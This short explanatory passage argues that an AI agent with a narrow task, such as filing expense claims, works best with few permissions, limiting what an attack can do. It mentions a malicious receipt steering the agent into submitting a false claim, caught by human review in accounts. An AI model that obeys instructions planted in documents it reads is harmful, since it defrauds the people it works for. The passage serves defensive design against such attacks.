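An agent with a narrow task can work with few permissions, which limits the damage an attack can do. An agent that files expense claims needs to read receipts and submit forms to one system, but not to send emails, open other websites or approve payments. A malicious receipt could still make it submit a false claim, but someone in the accounts department could reject the claim before the company paid it.
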